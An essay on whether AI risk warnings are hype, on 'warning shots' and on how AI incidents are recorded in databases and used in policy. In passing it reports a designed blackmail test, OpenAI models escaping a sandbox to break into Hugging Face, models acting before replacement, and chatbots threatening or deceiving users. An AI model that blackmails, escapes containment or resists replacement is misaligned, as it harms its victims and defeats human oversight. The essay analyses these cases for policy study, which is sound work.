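Vinsel advises starting with people who are suffering and only then asking which technologies are involved. He praises the sociologist Julia Ticona, who studied insecure work by meeting workers at phone shops and petrol stations and learning how they used their phones. She found that much of the harm came from being tied into a digital system, whereas the usual account of a "digital divide" focuses on people shut out of one.

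In effect, Vinsel argues against letting focusing events set the agenda. In Kingdon's comparison, Vinsel would have researchers study the car accidents rather than the aeroplane crash. His method starts from existing suffering, so it is weaker on dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. A near miss at a nuclear plant causes little suffering, and officials who waited for people to be hurt would act too late.

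### How the argument reached AI

Vinsel himself applied the idea to chatbots in 2023, in *Don't Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI*, an article for business readers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had claimed that AI would eclipse the agricultural, industrial and internet revolutions put together. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, had published an open letter asking for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Vinsel thought both were "feverish visions" remote from what businesses could reliably do with the tools. He advised managers to ask what anybody knew and what the evidence was, rather than how the technology might evolve.

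Those are still good questions, though the answers have changed. The 2023 argument rested partly on how little the tools could do at the time. Critics can no longer say that AI in general can do so little, now that OpenAI's models have broken into a real company's servers.

Other writers extended the argument to fears of AI systems escaping human control. Horning describes critics who say such fears distract from automation at work and bias built into data. Vice devoted a podcast episode to the argument, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) treats extinction scenarios as wishful worries that concentrate control in a few hands and make a technology seem unavoidable whether or not anyone can build it.

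The critics Vinsel described were outsiders who believed the sellers' claims. In AI, the sellers give many of the warnings themselves, so the accusation is of salesmanship rather than gullibility. It takes two main forms, one about customers and one about rules.

Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that extinction warnings also promote the technology's extraordinary power to customers. Competitors make the accusation too. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, Altman accused Anthropic of using fear to sell its model Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had presented as able to get past sophisticated security measures. Altman runs Anthropic's chief rival, so he also had a commercial interest in what he said.

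The regulatory version of the argument is that companies talk about danger to gain influence over regulation, or to get rules that only large firms can afford to follow. Economists call the second aim regulatory capture. By September 2026, the question of what the companies stood to gain was prominent enough that ABC News built a story around it, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

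The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in 2025 that AI companies' enthusiasm for regulation was superficial. It noted that Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023 that regulation was "essential". Fifteen months later OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest AI developers, and Anthropic gave it only hedged support. The governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill.

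This evidence counts against the strongest version of the regulatory capture argument. SB 1047 applied to the biggest companies and mostly spared their smaller rivals, so it is hard to see why a firm that wanted to look dangerous to burden its competitors would resist it, unless it wanted a different bill. The facts better fit a milder version, in which talk of danger may have given companies a role in policymaking without leading to a statute. Most of the safety work that followed the warnings was voluntary, and firms such as Anthropic and Scale AI helped the British and American safety institutes set standards.

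Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) checked several of these claims in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rise. ChatGPT's popularity is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. They point out that the tobacco and energy industries used their influence to play risks down, and that frightening the public would be a risky strategy for a company that wants to avoid regulation. They found little support for the claim that such talk distracts from present harms, though they allow that it may distract somewhat. One of the paper's seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the 2023 letter, so readers who discount companies' warnings for self-interest should discount the paper somewhat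 too. Its evidence also ends in 2024, before the incidents that proponents of the criti-hype argument now have to explain.

### Four claims about an incident

People who call an AI incident hype may mean that somebody staged it, that it was smaller than reported, that careless people are blaming a wilful machine to avoid responsibility, or that the alarm will lead to the wrong rules. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a person can accept one and reject the rest. Commentators made several of these claims about the Hugging Face attack.

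Staging can mean inventing an event or designing a scenario to see what happens. Anthropic disclosed that it designed the blackmail scenario, so critics reveal nothing new by pointing this out. Invention would be proven if the supposed victim found no trace of an intrusion, or if testers had told the model to do what it later appeared to choose. If separate logs kept by the company and the victim agree on times and methods, invention is very unlikely. Testers can check how much the behaviour in a designed scenario depends on the design by removing details, such as the affair or the threat of replacement, and running the test again. If the blackmail stops whenever they remove some far-fetched detail, the result is weak evidence about ordinary use. If it continues in dull, realistic settings, the complaint about staging is much weaker.

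Critics who allege exaggeration accept that the event happened but dispute its size. In Facebook's voting experiment, for example, the effect was real and a headline about 280,000 extra voters was accurate, but the effect on any one user was tiny. The relevant facts about an AI incident are the number of attempts, the amount of human help and the quality of the victim's defences. A company exaggerates if it announces an "autonomous" attack but its technical report lists steps that engineers carried out by hand. The charge fails if outsiders test the same model under the same conditions and get similar results, or if the victim puts the damage higher than the company does. Outsiders can run such tests fairly easily once a model is on sale, but they can test an internal research model, like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, only if its maker gives them access.

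The negligence claim is that the machine did roughly what people had set it up to do. Swoboda and colleagues call a general form of this the argument from human frailty. On that view, AI is dangerous mainly because people are careless, hurried or malicious, and a system can do serious harm by following the instructions they gave, not the ones they should have given. Blaming the model can suit a company, as blaming a drunken captain suited the oil industry, because retraining one model is easier than admitting that management skimped on security. Investigators would look for missing access controls, ignored warnings and reckless instructions, and would check whether the model hid its actions or kept looking for workarounds after its developers blocked one.

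A direct test is to fix the carelessness and run the system again. If the behaviour disappears, negligence explains most of it, but if the model finds another route, negligence explains only how it got out the first time. Swoboda and colleagues warn against stretching the claim until nothing could refute it. Some human decision lies behind any technological harm, so the claim that all harm comes from human frailty is trivially true and doesn't help regulators decide what to do. Proof of negligence also strengthens the case for liability without making an incident less serious.

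The policy claim, that alarm leads to the wrong remedy, could be right even if every detail of the incident were true. Sharma's example is software meant to read emotions from faces. Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon worried that governments could use it to pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. That fear might lead to a ban on using it at protests, which would not help job applicants rejected by the same software or suspects under investigation. The ban would also imply that the product works, as its seller claims. Many scientists reject the underlying theory that each inner feeling has a uniform outward expression. European campaigners did better, in Sharma's account, by insisting that the technology was unsound. The EU's AI Act eventually banned it in workplaces and schools, though with exemptions for law enforcement.

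The claim can be tested by comparing the proposed rule with the incident. A rule supports the critics if it would not have prevented the incident or if it leaves the most common harms alone. The transfer of FEMA after September 11 would have supported them in this way. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, the technology journalist Karl Bode (2026) argues more broadly that American regulators no longer function and that the press's obsession with doomsday distracts from this. If he is right, even a well-designed AI law would achieve little, and the relevant evidence is whether agencies enforce the laws they already have.

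Swoboda and colleagues, however, argue that attention is not a fixed quantity. In 2024 Newsom vetoed the bill on catastrophic risks but signed several on deepfakes and other current problems, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These examples show that politicians can act on present harms while people argue about future ones, but they don't show that arguing about future harms takes no attention away from present ones.

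Emotion recognition is a nearly ideal case for the criti-hype argument, because the product probably cannot do what its sellers say, so alarm about it spreads a falsehood. The same complaint about a system that really can break into computers has to rest on exaggeration, negligence or bad remedies, each of which has to be shown case by case.

### Weighing a boast against a victim's report

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives a way to think about how much to believe a company that says its own model did something alarming. The reader starts with how likely the claim was before the new evidence, then considers how much more often this evidence would turn up if the claim were true than if it were false. The larger that ratio, the more the evidence should raise the reader's confidence in the claim.

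This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the method. There are 100 occasions on which an AI system might have broken into another firm's computers without human direction. It did so on 20 of them. On the other 80, engineers steered it, it failed, or somebody misread the logs.

| Invented example | The company boasts of it | The company admits it as a fault | A victim reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
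| Times this happens among the 20 true cases | 16 | 8 | 10 |
| Times this happens among the 80 false cases | 32 | 4 | 4 |
| Share of these statements that are true | 16 of 48, or 33% | 8 of 12, or 67% | 10 of 14, or 71% |

The boast raises the reader's confidence from 20% to 33%. The company readily announces true feats, but in this example it also announces many false ones, so the announcement is only twice as likely when the claim is true. The victim's report raises confidence to 71%. Victims stay silent about half of the true cases, perhaps because they never noticed or are embarrassed, but they are believable because they rarely report a break-in of this kind that did not happen.

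Suppose next that the company is cynical and boasts half the time whatever the facts. Readers would then see 10 true boasts and 40 false ones, and their confidence would stay at 20%. A boast that is equally likely whether or not it is true gives no information, so readers should keep their earlier estimate. They should lower it only if they believe the company is more likely to boast when an incident did not happen than when it did. People who treat a company's announcement as proof that the danger is imaginary overlook this.

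A boast and a victim's report together would raise confidence to about 83% if the two were independent, but often they are not. A victim may know that somebody broke in and learn only from the AI company that the intruder was a model, in which case the victim can confirm the break-in but not who was behind it. Victims also have a motive to blame AI, because an unstoppable AI attacker is a better excuse than an unpatched server. The more tempting that excuse becomes, the less a victim's report should raise confidence.

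The conclusion also depends on the reader's starting estimate. A reader who thought such a break-in had only a 2% chance of being genuine would raise that to about 4% after the boast and 17% after the victim's report. Two reasonable people can therefore read the same report, revise their views by the same rule and still disagree.

### Replies to the argument

The table treats admitting a fault as much better evidence than boasting because an admission can harm the company. A company that says its model broke into somebody else's computers invites a lawsuit from the victim and questions from prosecutors, insurers and regulators, and few companies would risk that for publicity. An admission is most convincing when nobody else could have discovered the incident. If the victim was about to go public anyway, the company loses less by speaking first and gains a chance to frame the story.

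Exaggeration carries some legal risk too. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, warned companies in 2023 not to claim that AI products could do more than they can. But Sharma, writing in 2024, found no case of it acting against a company for doing so. If that were the whole picture, companies would risk much less by boasting about their products than by admitting problems with them, and readers would be right to treat the two kinds of statement differently.

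In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes a widely read blog, rejects all the corporate explanations. He argues that experts outside the companies are as worried as those inside, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be very stupid. For the first point, he cites a survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, more than half of whom put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or higher. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) makes a similar point about Elon Musk, who gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before critics first called his warnings a sales tactic.

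These are good arguments against the theory that executives invented the danger to sell software, but they are less useful for judging a particular incident. Sincere belief makes an executive less likely to lie about an incident, but it does little to prevent mistakes. A founder who has sincerely feared AI for fifteen years may be quicker than a cynic to see rebellion in a badly configured test.

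The more general reply is that having a motive to say something does not make it false. Stricter building codes increased demand for the Californian engineers who pressed for them, but the earthquakes were real. Security firms sell protection against the attacks they describe. A vendor can profit from a true warning as easily as from a false one, so a profit motive is a reason to look for other evidence and cannot replace it.

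Doctorow has the best answer to this. He observes that Google and Facebook have misled advertisers about how many advertisements they show and to whom, and finds it strange that critics believe these companies only when they say their products work extremely well. A company's record matters more here than its motive, so companies that have overstated past results deserve less trust than those whose earlier claims held up when outsiders checked them.

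People can distrust AI companies and still believe that AI is dangerous. In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown, the digital rights group Fight for the Future published *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), a statement by its director, Evan Greer. Greer says that nobody can trust these "self-interested billionaires" or let the industry regulate itself, but that people should believe them when they say the technology is dangerous. Greer sees the companies' self-interest as a reason for strict, binding regulation instead of more voluntary promises, to hold companies accountable for harm already done and prevent more.

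## The debate over "warning shots" in AI safety

Some people who fear AI believe that governments will act only after something has gone badly wrong, and a few of them take comfort in this. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that the head of a leading AI company had privately described a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case, because "that would get governments to regulate".

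Most people who talk about warning shots have something much smaller than Chernobyl in mind. They hope such an incident would make regulation easier, because politicians find it hard to justify costly rules against a danger that has only been forecast. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* points out that after an accident, campaigners can ask politicians to respond to a failure that everybody has seen. It quotes a statement from before the Hugging Face attack in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly said that much stronger action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger".

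Chernobyl is a less encouraging example than the executive seems to have thought. Governments agreed two treaties within five months of the explosion in April 1986. This was unusually fast, in large part because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and lawyers to draft them. But the treaties only oblige countries to tell their neighbours about a nuclear accident and to help one another after it. A treaty on the safety of the reactors themselves was not agreed until 1994.

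### The argument from COVID-19

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the development of more powerful AI, argued against relying on warning shots in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022). He had advised people interested in AI risk to treat pandemic policy as a practice run. His test was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Few people do this work, governments often fund it, and no large industry depends on it. Soares argued that if governments would not ban it even after a pandemic had just killed millions of people, they would hardly restrain AI, which has enormous commercial interests behind it.

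Several readers thought Soares was drawing too much from one case. On the forum LessWrong, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a government can be bad at an easy task and good at a harder one. Another commenter suggested that slowing the spread of nuclear weapons had probably been harder than a ban on gain-of-function research would be. Others pointed to successes such as the preparations for the Y2K computer bug and the American programme to secure Soviet weapons after the Cold War. Soares's defenders answered that AI is harder than any of these, so it is a poor plan to rely on governments doing better than they ever have.

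One commenter recalled research finding that it is easy to ban things nobody much wants. Chemical weapons were of limited use on a modern battlefield, and manufacturers could replace the gases that damaged the ozone layer. AI is in high demand, which supports Soares's view even if COVID-19 is weak evidence for it.

Soares also allowed little time for policy to change. He was writing in 2022, less than three years after the pandemic began, while a commenter with experience of policy work said that campaigners normally expect to spend six to ten years on a major law. By August 2025 the United States seemed inclined to stop funding gain-of-function research, though there was little coordination between countries, according to *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. That effect is small and late, but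 it was not yet visible when Soares wrote.

Two AI safety researchers, Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, replied that they had never expected a warning shot to work mainly through governments. They hoped it would change what AI companies do. In the terms used above, that outcome is a voluntary commitment, which requires no legislation. In September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face attack, company heads called for a slowdown. This fits the researchers' hope better than the hope that a disaster would produce a law.

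### "A conclusion, not a fact or observation"

In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern doubts that the idea makes sense. He calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People call an event a disaster if it does serious damage, and can call it a minor bug if it does none. Someone who promises to take AI risk seriously after a warning shot is therefore only promising to do so once something convinces them.

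Gwern's example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in 2023. It had no means of carrying out the threats, so people laughed, set its words to music and shared jokes about it. He compares this to a small child who threatens to kill you. Adults find that funny because they know nearly all children grow up to be decent people, but nobody has the same assurance about AI systems. By the time a later model showed traces of the same persona, people were used to the behaviour and found it dull.

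Safety engineers call a version of this "normalisation of deviance". Staff notice a fault, nothing terrible happens, and they conclude that they can tolerate it. Investigators of plant explosions tend to find a string of such faults. The same near misses can therefore reassure one person and frighten another, and people still disagree in this way about the false alarms of the Cold War.

Gwern is right that the usual definition is circular, but writing down beforehand which observations would count avoids the problem. Birkland does this for disasters with his list of features. Oliver Guest instead drops the event from the definition in *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)*, written for the think tank Rethink Priorities. He defines the moment as the point after which concern is widespread enough among the relevant people to make extreme measures "possible, though not inevitable". A book or a gradual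 shift of opinion could bring this about, as could an accident. Guest's term is useful for describing a change in opinion, but it cannot help predict one.

### Four links in a chain

An incident can change policy in the way advocates hope only if it happens, people notice that AI caused it, they read it as evidence of a larger danger, and a workable proposal is ready. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, gives reasons to doubt that each condition will be met. A company's safeguards may stop every small attempt at misuse and fail only against a determined, well-equipped attacker, in which case the first public event could be a catastrophe. A cyberattack planned with AI may look like the work of a talented criminal gang, and investigators can take years to trace the origin of a pandemic. By the time they name AI as the cause, politicians may have moved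 on.

Even when people trace an event to AI, they can draw a different lesson from it. Any system that fails in a survivable way is probably much weaker than the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, so its failure is weak direct evidence about superintelligence. If Anyone Builds It imagines a terrorist who uses AI to make a bioweapon. AI companies might respond that the world urgently needs better AI to defend against pandemics. An event might even increase demand for the technology. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with reducing its casualties by up to 30%, so film of an armed machine in combat may prompt other countries to order some.

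The last link can fail because the wrong proposal is ready. Leicht compares this to the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built against a repeat of the First World War, which German forces went around in 1940. A deepfake that causes a stock market panic might produce a law on deepfakes. Job losses would bring in unions and employers' groups rather than the people who have spent years on AI safety.

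The table gives each link an invented probability, on the assumption that the earlier links have held.

| Link | How it can fail | Invented chance | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limited AI disaster happens | Safeguards hold until something much worse happens | 90% | 90% |
| People notice that AI caused it | It looks like an ordinary crime or fault | 50% | 45% |
| They see a larger danger in it | They treat it as a bug and patch it | 40% | 18% |
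| A suitable proposal is ready | Nobody has drafted one, or a rival proposal wins | 40% | 7% |

None of these links is hopeless, but the chance that all of them hold is about one in fourteen, or 7%. Even four links at 80% each would give only 41%. The table also shows where effort would help most. If the disaster were certain to happen, the total would rise only to 8%, whereas doubling the chance of having a proposal ready to 80% would double the total to 14%.

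Repeated incidents improve the odds, but by less than they would if the incidents were independent. An event that has already happened has an 8% chance of passing the other three links. With ten independent events, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 57%. But all ten would probably depend on the same set of available proposals. If there is a 40% chance that a suitable bill exists throughout and a 60% chance that it never does, the figure drops to 36%, and further incidents could not raise it above 40%.

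Even that assumes people judge each incident independently of earlier ones. Gwern's account implies that every harmless incident makes the next less alarming, and Leicht thinks the first shock settles the political sides and the laws, so later ones matter less. The evidence on disasters, such as the 1979 air crashes and California's earthquakes, is more favourable to the idea that repeated incidents can still influence policy.

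In reply to So8res, the forecaster Eli Lifland estimated a 75% chance of at least one warning shot, a 50% chance that people worried about AI would have a good plan, and a 35% chance that they would have the influence to carry it out. He gave the plan only a 5% chance of making the difference between catastrophe and a good future. These numbers, which he described as very rough, multiply to 0.66%. The first three multiply to 13%, which is the better estimate of whether an incident can change policy, because the 5% concerns whether the policy would be enough.

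In the same discussion, Thomas Larsen put the chance of a warning shot much lower, at under 10%, but thought that if one happened, there was an 80% chance it would lead people to put more resources into safety. He was thinking mostly of AI companies. The two forecasts therefore differ on how likely a warning shot is and on whom it would have to persuade.

### Preparing for an event

Almost everyone in the debate, including those who expect little from warning shots, recommends preparing for them. Some campaigners for a pause in AI development go further and say that an incident wins support roughly in proportion to how much persuading people did beforehand. They argue that a public with no prior idea of why AI might be dangerous will find an accident confusing, hear several rival explanations and forget it. One forum post, *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, fits this account.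 Its writer had read about the danger for years but first felt it after the Hugging Face attack.

Leicht supports funding better ways to determine quickly whether AI played a part in a crime or an outbreak, because the policy window opens when the harm occurs. He also wants safety advocates to ally with unions and AI ethicists before an event puts those groups at the centre of the debate. Others advise keeping draft laws ready and briefing officials early so that they know whom to call.

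*Preparing for a Warning Shot* gives reasons to expect ambiguous events in particular. Companies replace their models often, and a model that expects its successor to have different aims might attempt something clumsy before it is replaced. Current systems are also very good at some tasks and poor at others, so an attempt may fail halfway. Earlier writers tended to assume that a dangerous AI would behave well until it was sure of winning, in which case there would be no warning.

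Engineers may learn from an accident however politicians respond. Air crash investigators make flying safer by finding out exactly what broke, and some people expect AI to improve in the same way. *If Anyone Builds It* disputes the comparison. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA could trace the probable cause to particular wires and a leaking coolant line. The book argues that AI companies instead train a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. Investigators can use a model's logs to reconstruct what it did, as OpenAI asked outsiders to do after the Hugging Face attack, but explaining why the model did it is harder.

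### Whether it is wrong to hope for a disaster

The moral objection to hoping for a warning shot is that people who work on AI safety are trying to prevent disasters, so it is callous for them to look forward to one because it would make their work easier. The hope may also make them idle, since people who expect a disaster to convince others have less reason to argue their case now.

In forum replies, some readers found this unfair to people who merely expect a disaster and want to be ready for it, as hospitals do without being called callous. One suggested hoping instead for "windows of opportunity", which an election or a popular film can open without anyone dying. Another pointed out that political scientists already had a term, "focusing event", and recommended Birkland's 1998 article. Either term is an improvement, partly because neither implies that the event is a message about something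 worse. But changing the term does not answer the objection to the executive in Russell's story, who did call a disaster the best case.

A harder problem arises when researchers can fix a visible fault without fixing its cause. Suppose a new training method stops models from threatening users but leaves whatever produced the threats. Fewer people would be harmed this year, but the public would lose a warning. Some researchers have wondered whether they should avoid such work. Others distrust any argument for letting people suffer for a greater good. Their instinct seems sounder, since the harm is fairly certain and the benefit depends on every step in the chain described above.

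Researchers can instead demonstrate the danger in a laboratory, for example by removing a model's safety training and showing what it then does. This harms nobody, but critics can object that the result was staged, so the most ethical kind of warning is likely to be the least persuasive. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* adds that planning around warnings could tempt people to exaggerate weak evidence or manufacture an incident, and urges planners to discourage this openly. A single proven case of a manufactured incident would support the suspicion among critics of criti-hype that such events are staged.

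### How the chain compares with the record of disasters

Birkland's research especially supports the last two links, as the histories of the earthquake and oil spill laws show. Three Mile Island is a nearly perfect example of Gwern's point, because each side took the accident as proof of its own view. It also counts against Leicht's claim that near misses attract little notice.

The disaster record is a poorer guide to the third link. A hospital that collapses in an earthquake shows legislators roughly what the next earthquake will do. After an AI warning shot, legislators would have to be persuaded about a system that nobody has built and that may fail in a different way. The nearest parallel in Birkland's work with DeLeo is bird flu, where officials acted on what the virus might become. However, they could look to the 1918 influenza pandemic as an example, and AI has no such precedent.

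Disaster research also covers hazards for which legislation has no deadline. Congress took decades to pass an earthquake act, and although people died in the meantime, the delay did not increase the danger. Those who fear superintelligence think the danger from it grows every year and that one failure could be final, so they see no use in a law that arrives after several decades of incidents.

Part of the disagreement over whether warning shots "work" comes from different standards for success. Birkland counts a shift in what Congress discusses as an effect, and would count a modest reporting law as a substantial one. Soares and Yudkowsky want governments to stop the development of more powerful AI, and could regard the same law as a failure. *If Anyone Builds It* allows that politicians might use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, much as the American government used the September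 11 attacks to justify invading Iraq, which had little to do with them. The book gives this as a reason to have supporters in government beforehand. Such a ban would also be a remedy that does not match the incident, which critics of AI alarm say they fear.

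## How AI incidents are recorded, reported and used in policy documents

An AI incident can influence policy only after somebody, usually a journalist, notices it, recognises that an AI system was involved and tells other people. The two best-known public records, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, consist mainly of news stories, so they mostly contain incidents that editors thought worth publishing.

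### How news stories become records

Sean McGregor, who started the AI Incident Database, modelled it on aviation, where investigators publish detailed accounts of accidents so that the industry can avoid repeating them. AI has no such investigators. Anyone can submit a published report to the database through a web form, and editors check it and group it with other reports of the same event. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes how a handful of people, mostly current or former editors, have sent in hundreds of reports, while most contributors have sent in one. An incident can have from 1 to 58 reports, but the number depends as much on an editor's diligence as on public interest. One prolific submitter told the researchers that the search for more articles ended when new ones added nothing or time ran out.

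Nearly all the reports are in English, and few contain enough technical detail for an engineer to learn from. Richards and colleagues list several critics who complain about the lack of technical detail, including Lupo, whose 2023 article *Risky Artificial Intelligence* is about the role of incidents in the path to regulation.

The OECD does much the same job with software. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and passes on clusters of stories that involve AI. OpenAI's language models then sort about 1,000 of these events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. Hazards are events that could plausibly have led to harm, including near misses. Between 10 and 30 events a day end up in the monitor, depending on which of the OECD's two figures one uses. OpenAI's models therefore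 help classify news about OpenAI, which is awkward but need not bias the results.

The monitor collects articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD warns that the software is likely to treat later ones as a separate event. This works better for a car crash than for a break-in whose culprit is not yet known. Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that it had been broken into, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. Because the announcements were five days apart, the monitor could easily have recorded one attack as two, unless the step that merges similar events caught the duplicate.

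### What the record leaves out

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters an incident must pass to appear in a public database. The harm must be detectable, and someone must recognise it as an AI failure. A record must exist and survive, and it must reach someone who will report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition.

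The biases at each of the six filters multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shocking chatbot reply in the United States has an 80% chance of passing each filter, while a lender's software that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English has a 40% chance. The database would hold about 26% of the chatbot cases and 0.4% of the lending cases, so a twofold difference at each filter becomes a 64-fold difference overall.

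The kinds of AI misbehaviour that worry safety researchers are probably among the least well recorded. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) attributes this to news coverage, which favours novel, emotive or deadly events, while most cases of an AI system deceiving its user are technical and kill nobody. Reports can also take weeks or months to reach a database. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which examined 1,901 incidents, the databases also over-represent large companies that operate in English.

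A rising number of incidents can mean that the systems are more dangerous, that more people use them or that reporters are more interested. Mengesha and colleagues show how little can be learned from the raw count. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots had encouraged users in the United States to harm themselves, or failed to discourage them. They found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 12 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because a few of them described many conversations at once. One of these entries relied on a statement by OpenAI about numbers of its users, which reporters could not have counted themselves.

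Self-driving cars allow a direct check of the database, because California requires every company testing them to report each collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the database's self-driving incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had at most 4 incidents in any month, while the state received up to 22 reports. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for slow reporting barely raised the correlation.

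From 2014 onwards, the database's highest monthly counts came after the Tesla death of 2016, the Uber death of 2018 and the October 2023 accident in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. After the two deaths, the counts returned to normal within 6 to 12 months. This is roughly what Birkland would expect of press attention after a disaster, so the database is a better guide to which crashes caused alarm than to how safe the cars were. Incidents per million miles seem to have fallen slightly as companies put more cars on the road, but the fall was too small to rule out chance.

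The database can also become news. A 2026 post on its blog described deepfake-enabled fraud as "now a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian* ran a headline about fraud on an industrial scale that described the post as a study. Abraham and colleagues use this example to show how much the public wants somebody to interpret the figures, and how careful that person needs to be.

They also briefly suggest that policymakers develop automated tools to flag incidents with more coverage than they deserve, such as "viral but low-severity cases". This would help an official who has to choose whether to act on a chatbot's embarrassing joke or a faulty benefits system. But if the tool measured severity by harm done, it would rate near misses as low-severity. Three Mile Island would have counted as a viral but low-severity case, and so would most AI misbehaviour incidents so far. A useful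 tool would need a separate score for what the event suggests could happen next, which people disagree about.

The OECD working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the stories in the OECD's own monitor into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some themes receive a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and others fluctuate. A theme's share can shrink while the number of stories about it grows. If privacy accounted for 20 stories out of 100 one year and 30 out of 300 the next, its share would halve even though the number of privacy stories rose by half. A shrinking share therefore suggests that a theme is getting less attention relative to others, and officials should not take it as a sign that the harm is receding.

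### Who answers when something goes wrong

Richards and colleagues accept that the AI Incident Database teaches engineers little, but think it is more useful as a record of how people react to incidents. They downloaded all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports on 10 March 2025 and sorted the incidents by who was harmed, who had developed the system and who was running it. They then read the material on 48 incidents that had at least one report tagged by editors as a response (163 tagged reports in all), and grouped similar incidents to see which kinds drew a response.

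The editors created the tag for official statements that companies volunteer about their own failures. Only five of the 163 qualified, although the paper also gives the total as 64 in one place. They include Microsoft's blog post about its chatbot Tay, which had posted racist messages, and a report on a security robot that ran into a toddler in a shopping centre. In these statements, the companies promised to learn and improve but did not explain what they had learned or would do differently.

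Other tagged reports quoted companies answering journalists' questions, often by blaming somebody else. When reporters accused *Sports Illustrated* of publishing articles by invented authors, a spokesperson for the publisher said a supplier had provided the articles and given assurances that people wrote them. After software predicted sepsis badly in a hospital, its developer pointed out that customers could adjust it. Jack in the Box and ValuJet gave the same kind of explanation.

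Companies were no more likely to respond when they were publicly identified. The developer and the organisation running the system were the same in 45% of all incidents but in only 33% of those with a response. Incidents where nobody knew who was behind the system, four fifths of which involved deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of incidents with a response. In these cases, the response came from victims, parents, police and politicians.

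The paper gives no overall figure for how often lawmakers responded. The closest it comes is a count from seven incidents in which a company's own system harmed its users and the database records a response. Legislators held the company to account in three of them, in some cases under existing trading or data law. The seven were chosen because somebody had responded, so the count doesn't show how often incidents lead to political action. It does suggest that officials find it easier to apply an existing law than to pass a new one in response to an incident. No law covered the Tay incident, and the only response was the blog post.

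The fullest account of lawmakers responding to an incident concerns a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, where fake nude images of female students circulated in 2023. The police never recovered an image. Parents organised, one 14-year-old victim and her mother met members of Congress, and the state promised to draft a law. A Democrat and a Republican in Congress reintroduced a bill that would make sharing such images a crime. Several of the conditions Birkland describes were present: a definable group of victims, people willing to speak for them and an existing bill. The victims also faced no company as an opponent, which may explain why the politics were so easy. Richards and colleagues note that the debate largely ignored social media companies' role in hiding who made the images.

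But somebody used the app for its intended purpose, so this was misuse rather than misbehaviour. The strongest political response in the database is therefore weak evidence of how legislators would treat a system that acted against the wishes of a rich, well-known maker able to argue back.

Richards and colleagues also suspect that companies make more effort to respond when the victim is an organisation. Microsoft offered users a blog post after Tay, but in another case it opened an official investigation within a month of harming an organisation. This compares only two incidents, and the database may have missed other responses because it holds only what people submitted. If the pattern is real, it would have made a response to the Hugging Face attack more likely.

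### Incidents in government documents

Policy documents can omit even famous incidents. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023), the political scientist Daniel Schiff looked for such events in 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the US federal government had listed as its key AI strategy papers. He read about 2,300 pages and labelled each relevant paragraph by the problems, solutions and events it discussed.

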